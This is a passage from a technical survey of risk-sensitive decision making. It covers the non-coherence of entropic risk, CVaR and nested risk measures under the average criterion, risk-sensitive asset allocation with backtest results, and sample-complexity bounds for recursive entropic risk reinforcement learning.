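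The entropic risk measure is not coherent. *On Average Risk-sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Obermayer and Stannat, 2015) defines a coherent risk measure as one that is convex and homogeneous. Convexity means that splitting resources between two options is never riskier than the weighted average of their risks. Homogeneity means that multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number. Entropic risk with λ > 0 is convex but not homogeneous, which is why two sticky systems that always change state together have more than twice the risk of one.

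Whether this is a fault depends on the decision maker. A firm that can survive a loss of one million but not of two may well regard the larger loss as more than twice as bad. Penalising variance has the same property, because doubling the costs quadruples the variance. The weight w also depends on the currency unit, just as λ does.

The exponential objective has other drawbacks that are harder to defend. When λ is large, J_λ can depend almost entirely on a very unlikely run of bad periods. If costs are unbounded, J_λ may be infinite even when the variance is finite. λ also has no everyday meaning, although an entropy budget can tie it to the amount of data used to estimate the model.

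### Coherent measures in the long run

The best-known coherent alternative is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share α of outcomes. "The average of the worst 5%" is much easier to explain than "λ = 0.1". But when CVaR is applied to the total cost, its penalty per period vanishes as the horizon T grows. Because CVaR is homogeneous, dividing the total by T before or after taking the CVaR makes no difference, and the average cost converges to its mean. For the sticky policy, the CVaR of the average cost at α = 5% is about 0.53 over 10,000 periods and 0.503 over a million, and it converges to 0.5, the same limit as for switching. The exponential objective keeps its penalty in the long run only because it isn't homogeneous.

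One remedy is to apply the risk measure one period at a time. In the multiplicative Poisson equation, the entropic risk of h in the next state appears after the cost of the present state. Replacing it with another one-period risk measure R gives

J + h_i = c_i + R(h in the next state).

With CVaR at α = 95%, the decision maker ignores the best 5% of possible next states. This raises the sticky policy's chance of entering state B from 0.1 to 0.105 and lowers its chance of leaving B from 0.1 to 0.053. J is then 0.667 for the sticky policy and 0.526 for the switching policy. Doubling the costs doubles both values.

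At α = 90% or below, however, J for the sticky policy is 1. The system leaves B with probability 0.1, so ignoring the best 10% of outcomes excludes every outcome in which it leaves. Entropic risk approaches 1 only as λ goes to infinity. The repeated measure is also harder to interpret, because J is no longer the CVaR of any total.

Shen and colleagues prove that the equation has a solution and that an optimal policy exists for a broad family of one-period measures. Their conditions limit how far costs and risks can grow and require the chain to mix. The family includes measures that are neither convex nor concave, because experiments in behavioural economics show that people are not always risk-averse.

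Wang and Delage (2025) gave planning and learning algorithms that, according to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), provably find optimal policies for general risk measures under the average criterion, whereas earlier work mainly showed that such policies exist. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) classes Wang and Delage's approach as nested, like the equation above, and notes that CVaR has been studied much less for long-run averages than for discounted totals.

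### Investing for long-run growth

Finance has taken up the exponential objective more than most fields, partly because wealth compounds. If V(T) is an investor's wealth at time T, the natural total is log V(T), which adds up over time. Treating −log V(T) as the total cost turns minimising J_λ into maximising

−(1/(λT)) × log E[V(T)^(−λ)] ≈ growth rate − (λ/2) × long-run variance of log wealth,

for large T. Bielecki, Pliska and Sherris (2000), in *Risk sensitive asset allocation*, use θ = 2λ, so their penalty is θ/4 times the variance. A change of currency only adds a constant to log wealth, so λ is a pure number here and the problem with units disappears. At λ = 0 the objective is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected growth rate. Fleming and Sheu (2002), in *Risk-sensitive control and an optimal investment model II*, treat the same problem as maximising the long-run growth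 of expected utility when utility is a power of wealth.

Bielecki and colleagues let the expected returns depend on economic factors such as interest rates. If the random shocks to the factors are uncorrelated with those to asset prices, the best portfolio at each moment maximises the expected return minus (λ + 1)/2 times the variance of the return. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly even with many factors and limits on borrowing. They conjecture that if the shocks are correlated, the best portfolio also contains a hedging term.

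In the example with one stock index and a bank account, the index has an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 20% when the interest rate is at its usual 5%. If the rate stayed at 5%, the best share to hold in the index would be 1.25/(1 + λ).

| Risk factor λ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 125% | 62.5% | 31% |
| Long-run growth per year | 8.1% | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Volatility of log wealth | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

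Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers growth by less than one percentage point and halves the volatility. The approximation is exact here because log wealth is normally distributed.

They also tested the method on US data from January 1983 to November 1997, starting with $1,000 and rebalancing monthly between stocks and cash. The rows below have similar volatility.

| Strategy | λ | Mean annual return | Volatility | Final wealth | Annual turnover |
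|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% in stocks | – | 18.0% | 14.0% | $10,181 | 0% |
| Risk-sensitive, no factors | 5 | 16.2% | 13.3% | $8,216 | 85% |
| Risk-sensitive, short interest rate | 6 | 16.0% | 14.2% | $7,855 | 154% |
| Risk-sensitive, three factors | 3 | 19.6% | 14.3% | $12,403 | 429% |

The strategies with no factors or one factor did worse than a constant share in stocks at every level of volatility. Only the version with three factors (two interest rates and the dividend yield) did better, and the dividend yield breaks the assumption of uncorrelated shocks. The test also ignored trading costs. A constant share with the same volatility would have returned about 18.2%, so costs of roughly 0.3% of the amount traded would have cancelled the advantage. Bielecki and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such strategies beat conventional ones.

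In the Australian test, from 1985 to 1997, the three-factor strategy without borrowing or short sales turned $1,000 into $6,588 at λ = 0 and $8,473 at λ = 5. If the model were right, λ = 0 should give the highest growth. One explanation is that the estimated returns were inaccurate and a larger λ limited the damage, as the robustness guarantee would suggest. But this is one historical period, so the result could be luck, and in the three-factor US test the strategy ended with the most money at λ = 0.

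Bielecki and Pliska (2003), in *Economic Properties of the Risk Sensitive Criterion*, defend the objective by arguing that practitioners already look for the best trade-off between average return and average volatility. *Game-theoretic approach to risk-sensitive benchmarked asset management* (2015) notes that the original model has no transaction costs, and describes a later version by Davis and Lleo in which the investor tries to outperform a benchmark.

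Another approach replaces λ with a target, and maximises the probability of beating it or minimises the probability of missing it. *On long term investment optimality* (2016) reports that the risk-sensitive portfolio for a suitable λ also solves this problem, although the proof doesn't cover every model. In the example with a fixed interest rate, an investor who wants to minimise the long-run chance of growing by less than 6% a year should hold 71% in stocks, which is the optimal share at λ = 0.77. An investor can therefore judge a value of λ by the target it corresponds to. But the benefit builds very slowly. After 30 years, the chance of falling short is still 28%, compared with 32% at λ = 0.

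### Repeated entropic risk with discounting

The nesting identity breaks when the decision maker discounts later costs, because the effective risk factor then shrinks over time. Many recent papers keep λ fixed instead and apply entropic risk to the discounted future in every period:

V_i = min over a of [c(i,a) + β × (1/λ) log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(λV_j)].

This is recursive entropic risk. Each application of the right-hand side shrinks the difference between two candidate solutions by at least the factor β, so V is unique and some stationary policy is optimal. However, V is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted total. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prove that for a fixed policy the gap between V and that entropic risk shrinks at least in proportion to λ as λ goes to zero.

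The recursive version is closer to J_λ. For the switching policy at λ = 1, (1 − β) × V approaches J_λ as β goes to 1, while the same product for the entropic risk of the discounted total has a lower limit. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* that the risk of the total is easier to interpret, but may let a system enter dangerous states as long as the whole path looks acceptable. They add that the recursive version discourages this at every step, sometimes too strongly.

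They also ask how many simulated transitions an algorithm needs to learn V to within ε. With S states, A actions and costs between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least

S × A × e^(λ/(1−β)) / (λ²ε²)

samples. Their own algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then solves the estimated model. Their guarantee for it had the exponent 2λ/(1 − β), twice that of the lower bound. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the factor of 2. For learning V, the two bounds now differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − β)², again without logarithms. The table shows the exponential factors at β = 0.95.

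| Risk factor λ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound and 2026 refinement | 7.4 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Earlier guarantee | 55 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Solving the risk-neutral problem takes about S × A/((1 − β)³ε²) samples, with no exponential factor. At β = 0.95, 1/(1 − β)³ is 8,000.

Often only old records are available, not a simulator that can start from any state. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study this case in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, using an algorithm that penalises actions for which the records contain little evidence. The number of records needed still depends exponentially on λ/(1 − β), and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. It also depends on how well the records cover the states and actions that the optimal policy would use.

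The worst case is a system that takes a very long time to recover from a bad state, so V can differ between states by almost 1/(1 − β). The differences are much smaller in a system that recovers sooner. Under the sticky policy at λ = 0.1, starting in B instead of A is equivalent to a one-off cost of only 4.86, even without discounting, and exp(0.1 × 4.86) is about 1.6.
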